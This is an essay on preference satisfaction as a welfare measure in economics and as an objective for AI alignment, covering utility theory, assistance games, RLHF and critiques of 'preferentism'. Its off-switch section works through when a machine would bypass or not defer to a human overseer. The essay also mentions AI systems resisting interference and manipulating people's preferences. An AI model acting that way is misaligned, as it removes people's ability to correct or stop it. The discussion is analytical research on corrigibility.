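# Preference Satisfaction as a Measure of Welfare and as an Objective for AI

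## Welfare, preference and utility in economics

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Economists need to measure it when they ask whether a tax, a road or a trade deal leaves people better off. Most use preference satisfaction, which counts a person as better off when outcomes they rank higher come about. The same measure has since spread to computer science. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with a chosen target, such as their users' instructions or people's preferences. It needs an objective because developers train these systems by scoring what they do, and must decide what to reward.

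A preference, in this usage, is a ranking of one option above another, all things considered. It is not the same as a liking or a craving. Someone can crave a cigarette and still prefer not to smoke.

### Three kinds of theory about welfare

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, which Fumagalli (2025) defines in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. According to mental state theories, people are well off to the extent that they have certain experiences, such as pleasure or happiness. The best-known mental state theory is hedonism, which counts only pleasure and pain. According to preference satisfaction theories, people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer. According to objective list theories, people are well off to the extent that they have certain goods, such as health, education and friendship, whether or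 not they enjoy or want them.

Philosophers most often distinguish mental state theories of welfare from preference satisfaction theories using the experience machine, which Robert Nozick described in 1974 and which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* discusses at length. The machine gives a person whatever experiences she values most, and once inside she does not know that she is in it. Suppose a woman who longs to write a great novel plugs in, and for the rest of her life it seems to her that she has written one. On a mental state theory, her life goes superbly. On a preference satisfaction theory, it goes much less well, because she wanted to write a novel, not to have the experience of writing one, and she has not written one.

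If she has instead thought the matter over and prefers the machine to any life outside it, she gets what she prefers, so the preference theorist has to agree with the hedonist that her life goes well. An objective list theorist who counts knowledge, friendship and achievement as goods will still think she is missing most of what matters. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, and many readers have agreed, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick run-through of this one case.

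The word "satisfaction" causes some confusion because a preference is satisfied when the thing preferred happens, whether or not anyone feels satisfied. If a father wants his daughter to flourish abroad and she does, his preference is satisfied even if he never hears of it.

### From pleasure to rankings

Economists began with the inherited idea that welfare is pleasure, which one could in principle add up, and turned to preferences later. Bentham (1789) set out the procedure in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. For each person an act affects, one values every pleasure and pain it produces by how intense, long, certain and near it is. One also counts the further pleasures and pains that follow from these, then subtracts the pains from the pleasures. The final step is to add up the balances for everyone affected.

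Bentham did not expect legislators to go through all this before every decision, only to keep it in view. He also noticed that people who buy land price it by how long they will hold it, how certain they are to get it and how soon. They never price the intensity of the pleasures it will bring, because that depends on what each owner does with it. The market therefore gave him evidence about most of his quantities but not about intensity, which is the hardest to observe.

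In the 1870s William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras rebuilt the theory of prices on utility, by which they meant, roughly, the satisfaction a buyer gets from a good, and in particular from one more unit of it. Lenfant's *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement*, a review of Ivan Moscati's history of the subject, describes how these economists and the physicists of their day understood measurement. To measure something was to find how many times a unit fits into it, as a metre fits into the length of a wall, but nobody had such a unit for satisfaction.

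Around 1900 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto found a way to explain what people buy using only the order in which they rank bundles of goods. He could attach numbers to the bundles, with higher numbers for those ranked higher, and treat the numbers only as an index of the ranking. But Pareto was not consistent. Lenfant notes that he also supposed people can judge one change to be twice as preferable as another, which a ranking alone cannot express. Still, in the usual account, which Bocconi University's *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists* summarises, economists moved steadily towards rankings from Pareto until John Hicks's *Value and Capital* of 1939.

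Economists were also influenced by doubts about comparing satisfaction between people. Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, argued that no test could show whether one person gets more satisfaction from an income than another does, so economists had no scientific ground for claiming that a transfer from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. He held that economics is "neutral as between ends", and that anyone who favours such a transfer has to argue for it on other grounds.

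Paul Samuelson went further in a 1938 article in *Economica*. He argued that once economists stopped believing in utility as a psychological quantity, using it to explain behaviour became circular, because people were said to buy what had utility for them, and the evidence that it had utility was that they bought it. He also criticised the ranking approach because it still relied on assumptions about people's inner comparisons that introspection could not confirm. He proposed starting with people's purchases and inferring their rankings from them, a method now known as revealed preference.

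A shopper with £20 buys four loaves at £2 each and three cheeses at £4 each. Then bread rises to £3 and cheese falls to £2. Her old basket would now cost £18, but she spends her £20 on two loaves and seven cheeses instead. Since she chose the new basket when she could still afford the old one, the change in prices has made her better off by her own ranking. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, the purpose of this kind of inference was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had helped. The inference uses no information about pleasure, but it assumes that her ranking stayed the same between the two shopping trips.

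Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, re-examined Samuelson's work from 1936 to 1940 and found that from about the middle of 1938 Samuelson advocated utility in Pareto's sense, as a record of rankings. On this reading, the common picture of the young Samuelson as a behaviourist who wanted to free economics from utility altogether is misleading.

Measuring welfare by preferences rather than pleasure gave economists data to work with, because purchases, wages and house prices are on record, while pleasures are inside people's heads. It also let them discuss welfare without adopting an official view of the good life. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Economics* explains, the preference measure is a way to find out what is good for a person, and it leaves the content of that good open. An economist who uses it does not need an opinion on whether opera is better than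 darts. The measure was also politically convenient, since most economists already strongly opposed paternalism. If people's choices show what is good for them, a government can never make them better off by steering those choices.

Using preference satisfaction to measure welfare depends on the assumption that people prefer what is in fact better for them. Economic models typically describe people as well-informed and self-interested, which makes the assumption easy to accept within the models. It is harder to accept for real people, and a minority of prominent economists, including Richard Layard, have argued for going back to measuring happiness.

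### Orderings, utility functions and lotteries

A ranking has to be complete and transitive to serve this purpose. It is complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if a person who prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, also prefers X to Z. A ranking that meets both conditions is called a preference ordering.

The usual argument for transitivity is the "money pump". Suppose someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and will pay £1 for each swap to something preferred. Starting with Z, this person pays £1 to get Y, another to get X and a third to get Z, and so ends up with Z again but £3 poorer. Completeness has weaker support. Someone who understands little about two careers may sensibly refuse to rank them, and the philosopher Isaac Levi has argued that this is not irrational.

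A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for preferred options. U(X) > U(Y) exactly when the person prefers X to Y, and U(X) = U(Y) exactly when the person is indifferent between them. If Dana prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, Dana's utilities could be 3, 2 and 1, or equally 100, 2 and −7. Such a function is *ordinal*, meaning it represents only the ranking, so utilities of 3 and 1 don't imply that tea gives Dana three times as much pleasure as water.

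In a *cardinal* utility function, the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers are also meaningful. Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, have different zeros and different degrees, but if the step from a cold day to a mild one equals the step from a mild day to a hot one on one scale, it does on the other too. Likewise, replacing a cardinal function U with V = aU + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number, loses no information. Bentham's sums also require a true zero, where pleasure and pain balance, and a unit that is the same for everybody.

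Cardinal utility returned in 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences among lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. They proved that if a person's preferences among lotteries meet four conditions, one can give each outcome a utility such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher *expected utility*, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

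The first two conditions are completeness and transitivity. The third, continuity, requires that if a person ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as having B for certain. The fourth, independence, requires, for example, that a person who prefers A to B also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, provided the other 70% brings the same thing either way.

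Utility numbers can be derived from a person's preferences between gambles. Suppose Dana would rather spend a week by the sea than in a city, and rather in a city than at home. Let the sea have a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. If Dana is indifferent between the city for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the sea and a 30% chance of home, the city has a utility of 0.7. The 1 and the 0 are arbitrary, but once they are set, Dana's preferences determine every other number.

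Economists spent about a decade arguing over what a number like 0.7 means. It might reflect how much Dana likes cities or how much she dislikes taking chances, and her choices alone do not show which. According to Lenfant, the decision theorists came to treat the numbers as a convention that helps predict choices, not as a measurement of anything in the mind. The independence condition has also had persistent critics, including the French economist Maurice Allais, who opposed the theory at a conference in Paris in 1952. Even if we accept all four conditions, each person has a separate scale. Dana's 1 and a neighbour's 1 are both arbitrary, so the result does not justify adding them together.

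### Judging changes that affect many people

Most economists came to doubt that they could compare different people's utilities, so they looked for ways to judge changes without doing so. The simplest is to ask whether a change is a Pareto improvement, meaning that at least one person prefers the result and nobody prefers the original situation. A situation is Pareto efficient if no Pareto improvement is possible.

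Pareto efficiency is a very undemanding standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on economics gives an example in which people care only about how much they have to eat and always want more. A world in which millions starve but no food is wasted is then Pareto efficient, while one in which nobody starves but some food is wasted is not.

Most policies have losers as well as winners, so few are Pareto improvements. Cost-benefit analysis, the standard tool for such cases, tests whether the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. This requires measuring everyone's gains and losses in money. Analysts measure a winner's gain by willingness to pay, which is the most money that person would give up to get the change, and a loser's loss by the least money that person would accept to put up with it.

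Both figures depend on how much money people have. Suppose Ana earns £400 a day and Ben earns £50, and a council is considering diverting lorries from Ana's street to Ben's. Ana would give up a day's pay to be rid of the noise, and Ben would want a day's pay to put up with it. These amounts represent the same hours of work, but in money the gain is £400 and the loss £50, so the diversion shows a net benefit of £350 and passes the test. If their incomes were swapped and their feelings about lorries stayed the same, the diversion would fail by £350. Ben may not receive his £50 either, because the test requires only that Ana *could* pay it. Analysts can correct roughly for differences in wealth, but they often don't.

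*Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (Hausman and McPherson, 2009) describes cost-benefit analysis as assuming that preference satisfaction measures welfare and that willingness to pay indicates preferences. The lorry example raises a problem for the second assumption. Willingness to pay may correctly show that Ana prefers a quiet street to £399 and that Ben prefers £51 to a quiet street, but it doesn't show whose preference should count for more.

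A social welfare function is a rule that turns the welfare or preferences of many people into one ranking of outcomes. Suppose that welfare is comparable between people, and that one policy gives Ana 10 units of welfare and Ben 2, while another gives Ana 6 and Ben 5. Neither policy is a Pareto improvement on the other. A rule that adds up welfare ranks the first policy higher, by 12 to 11. A rule that gives priority to the worst-off person ranks the second higher, because 5 is more than 2. Choosing a rule involves a moral judgement, and both of these rules use comparisons between people that ordinal utilities do not provide.

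### "Welfare" as a technical term

Some economists would say that much of this misses the point. According to Fumagalli, they posit no substantive relation between preference satisfaction and welfare, and use "welfare" only as a technical term for a person's preference ranking. They are free to define the word this way, and on their definition it is trivially true that people who get what they prefer have more welfare.

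But the definition also removes the ordinary reason to care about welfare. In the ordinary sense, a policy that raises Ben's welfare makes his life go better, which counts in the policy's favour. In the technical sense, it only brings about a result that Ben ranks higher. If the economist had called the ranking "K" instead, nobody would think that a rise in K was in itself a reason to divert traffic. There may well be reasons to give people what they prefer, such as respect for their right to run their own lives, but these don't follow from the definition and have to be argued for separately.

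Hersch (2015), in *Can an Evidential Account Justify Relying on Preferences for Well-Being Policy?*, observes that economic theory has no intrinsic need to link preferences with well-being. Economists can predict the price of cheese, for example, without assuming such a link. Policy-makers need it when they use people's choices to judge whether a policy has done those people good. A developer needs it for the same reason when building a machine to satisfy people's preferences on the ground that this will benefit them.

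## How AI alignment came to aim at satisfying preferences

For most of the history of AI, researchers took a machine's objective as given. Someone wrote down a goal, such as winning at chess or finding the shortest route, and researchers worked on building a machine that would reach it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this approach the standard model. It works for chess, where the goal is easy to state in full. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that it fails in the wider world because people almost always leave something out of the objective. King Midas, for example, asked that everything he touched turn to gold, but didn't make an exception for his food. A highly capable machine would pursue an incomplete objective anyway, and it would have a reason to stop people from interfering, since they could prevent it from achieving that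 objective.

Russell proposes instead to build machines that pursue people's own objectives, which he describes as preferences. This turns the welfare economist's measure into a design goal.

### Russell's three principles

Russell proposed three principles in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and he restates them in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences."
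2. The machine starts out uncertain about what people prefer.
3. Its evidence about what they prefer comes, in the end, from how they behave.

The first principle rules out any goal of the machine's own, including survival. In *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Russell explains that such a machine would still keep itself in working order, but only because a broken machine can't help anyone. He gives a similar answer to people who worry that helpful machines will make us dependent. People prefer not to become feeble, so a machine that satisfies their preferences would sometimes refuse to help, as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces. This reply works only if people hold that preference strongly enough to outweigh the convenience of being helped.

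Russell relies on the second principle, that the machine is uncertain about the objective, for safety. This uncertainty matters only when more evidence can arrive, because then the machine has a reason to ask, wait and accept correction. A machine that gives an objective a 60% chance of being right, and can never learn more, may as well average over the possible objectives and pursue the average as if it were certain.

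In the third principle, "behaviour" covers much more than the purchases from which Samuelson inferred rankings. Russell includes commands, requests, permissions and failures to act, as well as the objects and institutions people have made. Stating a preference is also behaviour, so stated preferences are evidence too.

### Why "preferences" and not "values"

Critics often ask Russell whose values he plans to put into the machines. In a passage of *Human Compatible* that Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell answers that he uses "value" in the technical sense of economics and AI, where it is roughly the same as utility and measures how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". Since "values" in ordinary speech are what people turn to when they face a moral dilemma, he chose the word "preferences" so that readers would not think he wanted to install a moral code, least of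 all his own. The machine's job would be to predict which life each person would prefer. In principle it could keep a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth, which Russell thinks is not too much to ask, given that Facebook already maintains more than two billion profiles.

The preferences he has in mind are also much broader than a preference for tea over coffee. They are preferences "among lotteries over complete futures", in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense of "lottery". Ranking whole futures helps with some familiar problems. For example, a smoker who reaches for a cigarette may still prefer a life in which she quits to one in which she doesn't.

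*Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a forum post about the book, describes the idea as a test in which someone watches films of the different lives they could lead, from start to finish, and says which they would pick. The post objects that nobody could take in so many lives, and that even an enormous computer would have to simplify them before comparing them. Someone would have to decide what to leave out of the films, and that decision could easily change which life the person picks. Russell wants machines to satisfy preferences about complete futures, but nobody has ever chosen between two of these, so a machine would have to work out such preferences from clicks, requests and other small choices.

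### What Russell concedes

Russell lists several problems that his proposal does not solve. One is that people's actions often don't reflect their preferences. Someone who loses at chess made a bad move somewhere, and a machine that assumed every move was rational would conclude that the player wanted to lose.

Preferences also change. If a person wants different things in 2022 and 2035, the machine needs a rule for whether to satisfy the earlier preferences, the later ones, or some average of the two. Worse, it might gradually shape people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Russell notes that culture and propaganda already shape preferences in ways that benefit those in power.

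Some people prefer that others suffer. In his exchange with Gardels, Russell says that a right to life always overrides a deeply held religious belief that requires killing. That seems correct to most of us, but a machine couldn't learn it by adding up preferences. A plain sum includes the killer's preference along with everyone else's, so it would favor killing if enough people wanted it strongly enough. Russell's limit comes from a moral judgement about which preferences deserve weight.

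Most actions affect more than one person. Russell suggests that a simple machine could maximise the sum of everyone's utilities. He says this would respect the diversity of cultures, since the choice of an action that affected only Chinese people would depend only on their preferences. But the problems he lists as open include how to compare different people's utilities and how to handle preferences for being better off than one's neighbours, which cannot all be satisfied at once.

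### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) stated the proposal mathematically in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They started from an older method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers what reward they are pursuing. If the machine adopted that reward as its own, then after watching a person make coffee each morning, it would try to get coffee for itself. It should instead try to get coffee for the person. The older method also assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, but a person who knows that the machine is learning will often want to teach it.

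Their model, which researchers now call an assistance game, has two players, a human and a machine. It goes as follows:

1. The game begins with a state of the world and a parameter θ (theta), which fixes what the human prefers. The human observes θ. The machine has only a probability for each value that θ might take.
2. Both players observe the state of the world, and each chooses an action.
3. Both earn the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.
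4. Each sees what the other did, and the machine revises its probabilities for θ in the light of the human's action.
5. The world moves to a new state, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4. They aim for the largest total reward, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

Because the players share a reward, the human gains by teaching and the machine gains by learning, even though no one programmed teaching or learning as a goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a woman who values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She first makes two items in any mix. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

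Suppose θ is 0.52, so she likes paperclips very slightly more. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The machine infers that she favours paperclips and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8, for a total of 47.84. If she makes one of each, her own two items are worth only 1, but a machine that infers she is nearly indifferent makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. She therefore does best by making a pair she likes slightly less, because it conveys her preferences more accurately, and a machine that assumed she had made the pair she liked most would misread them.

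### The off switch

The most important result about assistance games concerns whether a machine will let people turn it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a machine with three options. It can take a planned action immediately, bypassing the human; it can switch itself off; or it can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the machine off.

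Suppose the machine gives a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to its being worth −10. The expected values are:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off: 0.
- Deferring to a human who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

Deferring is best by a wide margin. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The machine accepts the off switch because a press is evidence that the action was a mistake.

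Now suppose the human errs at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. When the action is good, she allows it with probability 1 − e, which contributes 6(1 − e). When it is bad, she allows it with probability e, which subtracts 4e. Deferring to her is then worth 6 − 10e. If she errs one time in ten, deferring is worth 5, which is still better than acting without her. If she errs four times in ten, it is worth 2, and the machine gains nothing by deferring. Above that rate, a machine designed only to do what is best for her will act without deferring to her.

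The threshold also falls as the machine grows more confident. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it defers only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the machine defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see some sense in this, giving the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

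What counts as an error depends on what +10 and −10 measure. If they measure how well the action serves the human's *preferences*, she errs only when her choice fails to express them, for example because she misunderstands the plan. If they measure her *welfare*, she also errs whenever she clearly prefers something that is bad for her. Anyone who builds such a machine to benefit people presumably cares about welfare. The case for deference then depends on the assumption that people's choices track what is good for them, which economists must also make when they use preferences to measure welfare.

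### Learning from comparisons

Developers train language models on human preferences using a simpler method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high numerical reward, but often nobody can write down a suitable reward. For example, people can easily recognise a good backflip but would struggle to define one in terms of joint angles.

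In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game. The contractors said which clip was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not be compared. A neural network, called the reward model, learned to predict these answers, and the system trained to earn a high score from it. Contractors judged new clips as training continued. Most of the tasks took between fifteen minutes and five hours of a person's time, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. The system learned a backflip from about an hour of feedback. Christiano and colleagues note that one can see their method as an assistance game in which the human's only move is to state a preference.

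To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is a formula in which the probability of choosing an option c depends on its utility U(c):

P(c) ∝ exp(βU(c))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp is the exponential function, so each extra unit of utility multiplies an option's chances by the same factor. β measures how reliably the person picks what they prefer. Dana's utilities for tea, coffee and water are 3, 2 and 1, so when β is 1, she picks tea 67% of the time, coffee 24% and water 9%. When β is 0, she chooses at random, and when it is 3, she picks tea 95% of the time. When outcomes are uncertain, expected utility replaces U(c). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the most common model of human choice in machine learning and alignment.

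With only two options, A and B, the formula becomes:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(A) − U(B))))

This is called the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper, and chess's Elo ratings use a version of it to predict who will win a game. The probability depends only on the difference between the two utilities. With β at 1, an answer that scores 2 beats an answer that scores 1 about 73% of the time, and so does an answer that scores 102 against one that scores 101. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility.

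The formula gives the gaps between scores a meaning that a ranking lacks, because it treats how consistently someone chooses A as a measure of how much they prefer A to the alternative. This is a strong assumption, and one of several limits on inferring preferences from choices. A shopper may always take the cheaper of two identical tins, for example, while hardly caring about the penny. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same formula in the off-switch game to model a human who sometimes errs. It implies, plausibly, that she errs less when more is at stake. With β at 0.2, she makes the wrong decision 12% of the time when the action is worth +10 or −10, and 45% of the time when it is worth +1 or −1.

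Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If it gives answer A a 73% chance and the annotator picks A, the penalty is 0.31, the negative natural logarithm of 0.73. If the annotator picks B, the penalty is 1.31. Training reduces the total penalty over thousands of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and threw out the pairs that contractors said they could not compare. But the finished reward model scores every clip, so it ranks those pairs too and cannot represent any incompleteness in people's preferences.

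For a language model, the last step is to have it answer many prompts, score the answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

### What developers use now

RLHF became famous with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and for a while it was nearly synonymous with everything developers do to a language model after its initial training on text. In the current edition (29 November 2026) of his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes it as one part of a process with three kinds of training. In instruction fine-tuning, the model learns the format of questions and answers from examples. In preference fine-tuning, developers use RLHF and related methods, mainly to shape style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest kind, developers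 reward the model for results that a program can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem.

Some related methods omit parts of the original method. Direct preference optimisation, for example, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Developers can also have another AI system make the comparisons. Verifiable rewards are a bigger departure, because they depend on whether an answer is correct, as with a proof, and not on whether anyone likes it. Preference training therefore matters most where there is no such check, as in advice, conversation and tact. These also seem to be the areas where what people like can most easily differ from what is good for them.

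Full assistance games have taken longer to become practical because they are hard to solve. *AssistanceZero* (2025) introduces an algorithm that can solve much larger ones than before. In tests in simulation and with real people, assistants trained this way outperformed those trained by other methods, including one modelled on how language models are pretrained and fine-tuned. They also learned to adapt when a person corrected them.

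### Preferentism and its four theses

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that Russell's proposal, RLHF and much else in alignment share a set of assumptions, which they call preferentism. They break it into four theses:

- **Describing people.** Human behaviour is well modelled as approximately maximising the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- **Defining rationality.** To be a rational agent is to maximise expected utility, and people should design and analyse AI systems by this standard.
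- **Serving one person.** An AI system aligned with a single person acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- **Serving many people.** An AI system aligned with several people acts to satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

One can hold some of these views without the others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues group them together and think most approaches to alignment assume at least two. They reject all four as general claims, but accept that fitting a reward function to people's judgements is reasonable for narrow tasks like planning a trip or buying groceries, where people readily trade cost against comfort or quality.

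Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that annotators in RLHF usually judge whether a response meets a standard rather than say what they want for themselves, even though developers describe the method as alignment with human preferences. Annotators answer questions such as how well a response follows the instructions, or which of two responses is less harmful. An annotator who likes short answers may still mark the longer one as better because the guidelines ask for completeness. On this view, the real target is the standard, and the preferences are only data from which the machine learns it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that alignment should aim openly at norms suited to the system's role, such as those of a good assistant.

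I think this is right about what annotators do, but it still relies on preferences more than it first appears to. Helpfulness is one of the usual standards, and it is difficult to say what helps a user without some view of what that user wants or what would be good for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences. The standard determines what the assistant should do with those preferences.

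### Six possible targets

If preferences are only one candidate, it helps to see the others. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that an AI system could do for a person:

1. **Instructions:** what the person tells it to do.
2. **Expressed intentions:** what the person means by those instructions.
3. **Revealed preferences:** what the person's behaviour suggests they prefer.
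4. **Informed preferences:** what the person would want it to do if they were rational and informed.
5. **Interest or well-being:** what is best for the person, objectively speaking.
6. **Values:** what it morally ought to do, as the person or society defines it.

These can all differ. Suppose a man is behind on his rent and has spent most evenings this month gambling online. He tells an AI system to "get me out of this hole". Taken literally, the instruction is about a hole in the ground, but he means his debts. His behaviour suggests that he prefers to gamble. If he understood the odds, he might want the system to block the betting sites, and that may also be best for him. If the quickest way to pay the rent is to deceive his sister into lending him money, the system morally ought not to help him do it, even if he would benefit.

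Gabriel favours the sixth target, with principles that leave room for people's instructions and interests. He suggests that the field has leaned towards the third because machines can observe behaviour and economists had already worked out the theory. More generally, reinforcement learning maximises a total, so it is probably easier to combine with moral theories that maximise something than with theories built on rights.

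### How common the assumption is

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (August 2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues tried to measure how far the field has adopted this way of thinking. They began with four influential papers on training AI systems from human feedback, including the one by Christiano and colleagues. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, ranked these by citations, and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two members of the team read each paper and answered thirteen questions about it.

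The table gives the main results, with the rate at which readers agreed on each question.

| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement between readers |
|---|---|---|
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Does not identify whose values it means | 91% | 80% |
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75% |
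| Describes values without social context | 66% | 53% |
| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51% |

Only 9% of the papers based values on principles instead of preferences. Only 29 of the 94 papers reported how many people had rated the AI's answers, usually fewer than 100.

The last two rows of the table deserve little weight because the readers disagreed about almost half of the papers. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but the figures they list for the individual questions average about 70%. The results on preferences and utility are more reliable, though some of the agreement there would be expected by chance, since nearly every paper got the same answer.

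A bigger problem is that the four papers they started their search from are all about training from human feedback, and papers that cite those four are much more likely than others to treat values as preferences. The 82% is therefore good evidence about the research that grew out of RLHF up to 2024, but it is probably too high for alignment research as a whole.

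## Inferring what people prefer from what they choose and say

A machine meant to satisfy people's preferences must first infer them, and its only evidence is a record of what people chose and perhaps what they said. To derive a preference ranking from that record, it needs some assumption about how people's choices and statements relate to their preferences.

### The weak axiom

Samuelson inferred how a shopper ranks goods from what she buys. This works only if her choices are consistent. The condition he relied on, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that a person who chooses x when y is available must not choose y on another occasion when x is available (Osmani, *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*).

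The shopper with £20 bought four loaves and three cheeses when bread cost £2 and cheese cost £4. When bread rose to £3 and cheese fell to £2, she bought two loaves and seven cheeses. That second basket would have cost £32 at the old prices, so she couldn't have bought it on the first trip, and her choices are consistent. Suppose she had instead bought six loaves and one cheese on the second trip. That basket costs £20 at the new prices and would have cost £16 at the old ones. She could then have afforded either basket on either trip, but chose a different one each time. Unless she is indifferent between them, no fixed ranking explains both purchases.

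The weak axiom only compares options two at a time, so a person can satisfy it while choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1950 the economist Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the condition to rule out loops of any length, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, describes how economists use these results today. They fit a utility function to observed choices and use it to predict others. A reward model does much the same with annotators' comparisons.

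### Beliefs and motives

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that we cannot infer people's preferences from their choices without also assuming something about what they believe and why they choose as they do.

In an example from Beck, Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she mistakes it for avocado. An observer who infers that she likes wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions about what she will choose to eat. To infer the right preference, the observer needs to know what she thought she was eating.

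Osmani retells an example of Sen's that shows why motives matter. A guest who sees one apple left on the table takes nothing, because he doesn't want to look greedy. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one. He chooses no apple over an apple in the first case and does the opposite in the second, which violates the weak axiom. But he isn't being irrational, because he wants both to eat fruit and to be polite, and he can do both only when there are two apples.

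One can repair the axiom by describing the options in more detail. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are then different options, and the guest never reverses himself. But this repair works for any behaviour, because if every option includes the full circumstances of the choice, nobody ever faces the same option twice and nobody can be inconsistent. To keep the axiom informative, someone has to decide which differences matter to the chooser, and that is part of what the choices were supposed to reveal.

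Some economists avoid these problems by defining a preference as just a pattern in what someone chooses. Beck replies that preferences could then no longer explain choices. "She ordered the falafel because she prefers it" would only mean that she ordered it because she tends to choose it. Dietrich and List (2012) argue in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that preferences are real mental states, which economists infer much as physicists infer electrons.

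An economist who only wants to forecast sales might not care who is right. But economists also use preferences to define welfare and rationality, as Anderson (2001) points out in *Unstrapping the straitjacket of 'preference'*, and for those purposes defining preference as choice causes trouble. It implies that Sam preferred the wasabi, and a machine built on it could never identify a choice as a mistake.

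### Many utility functions, one behaviour

Even if we know what a person believes and she never makes a mistake, her behaviour doesn't determine her utility function. Econometricians call this an identification problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines identification as whether the data can distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations.

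Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give several reasons for this. For example, suppose a woman makes coffee in her kitchen every morning. If she valued everything equally, any behaviour would be optimal for her, including making coffee. If she does value coffee, doubling all her utilities would not change what she does. She may also care little about the coffee and make it to get ten minutes alone in the kitchen.

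The doubling is harmless because it changes only the scale. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) likewise treats rewards that differ only by a constant as equivalent, since they lead to the same behaviour in every task. More generally, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a machine often doesn't need the exact reward function, because any function that leads to the right actions is enough.

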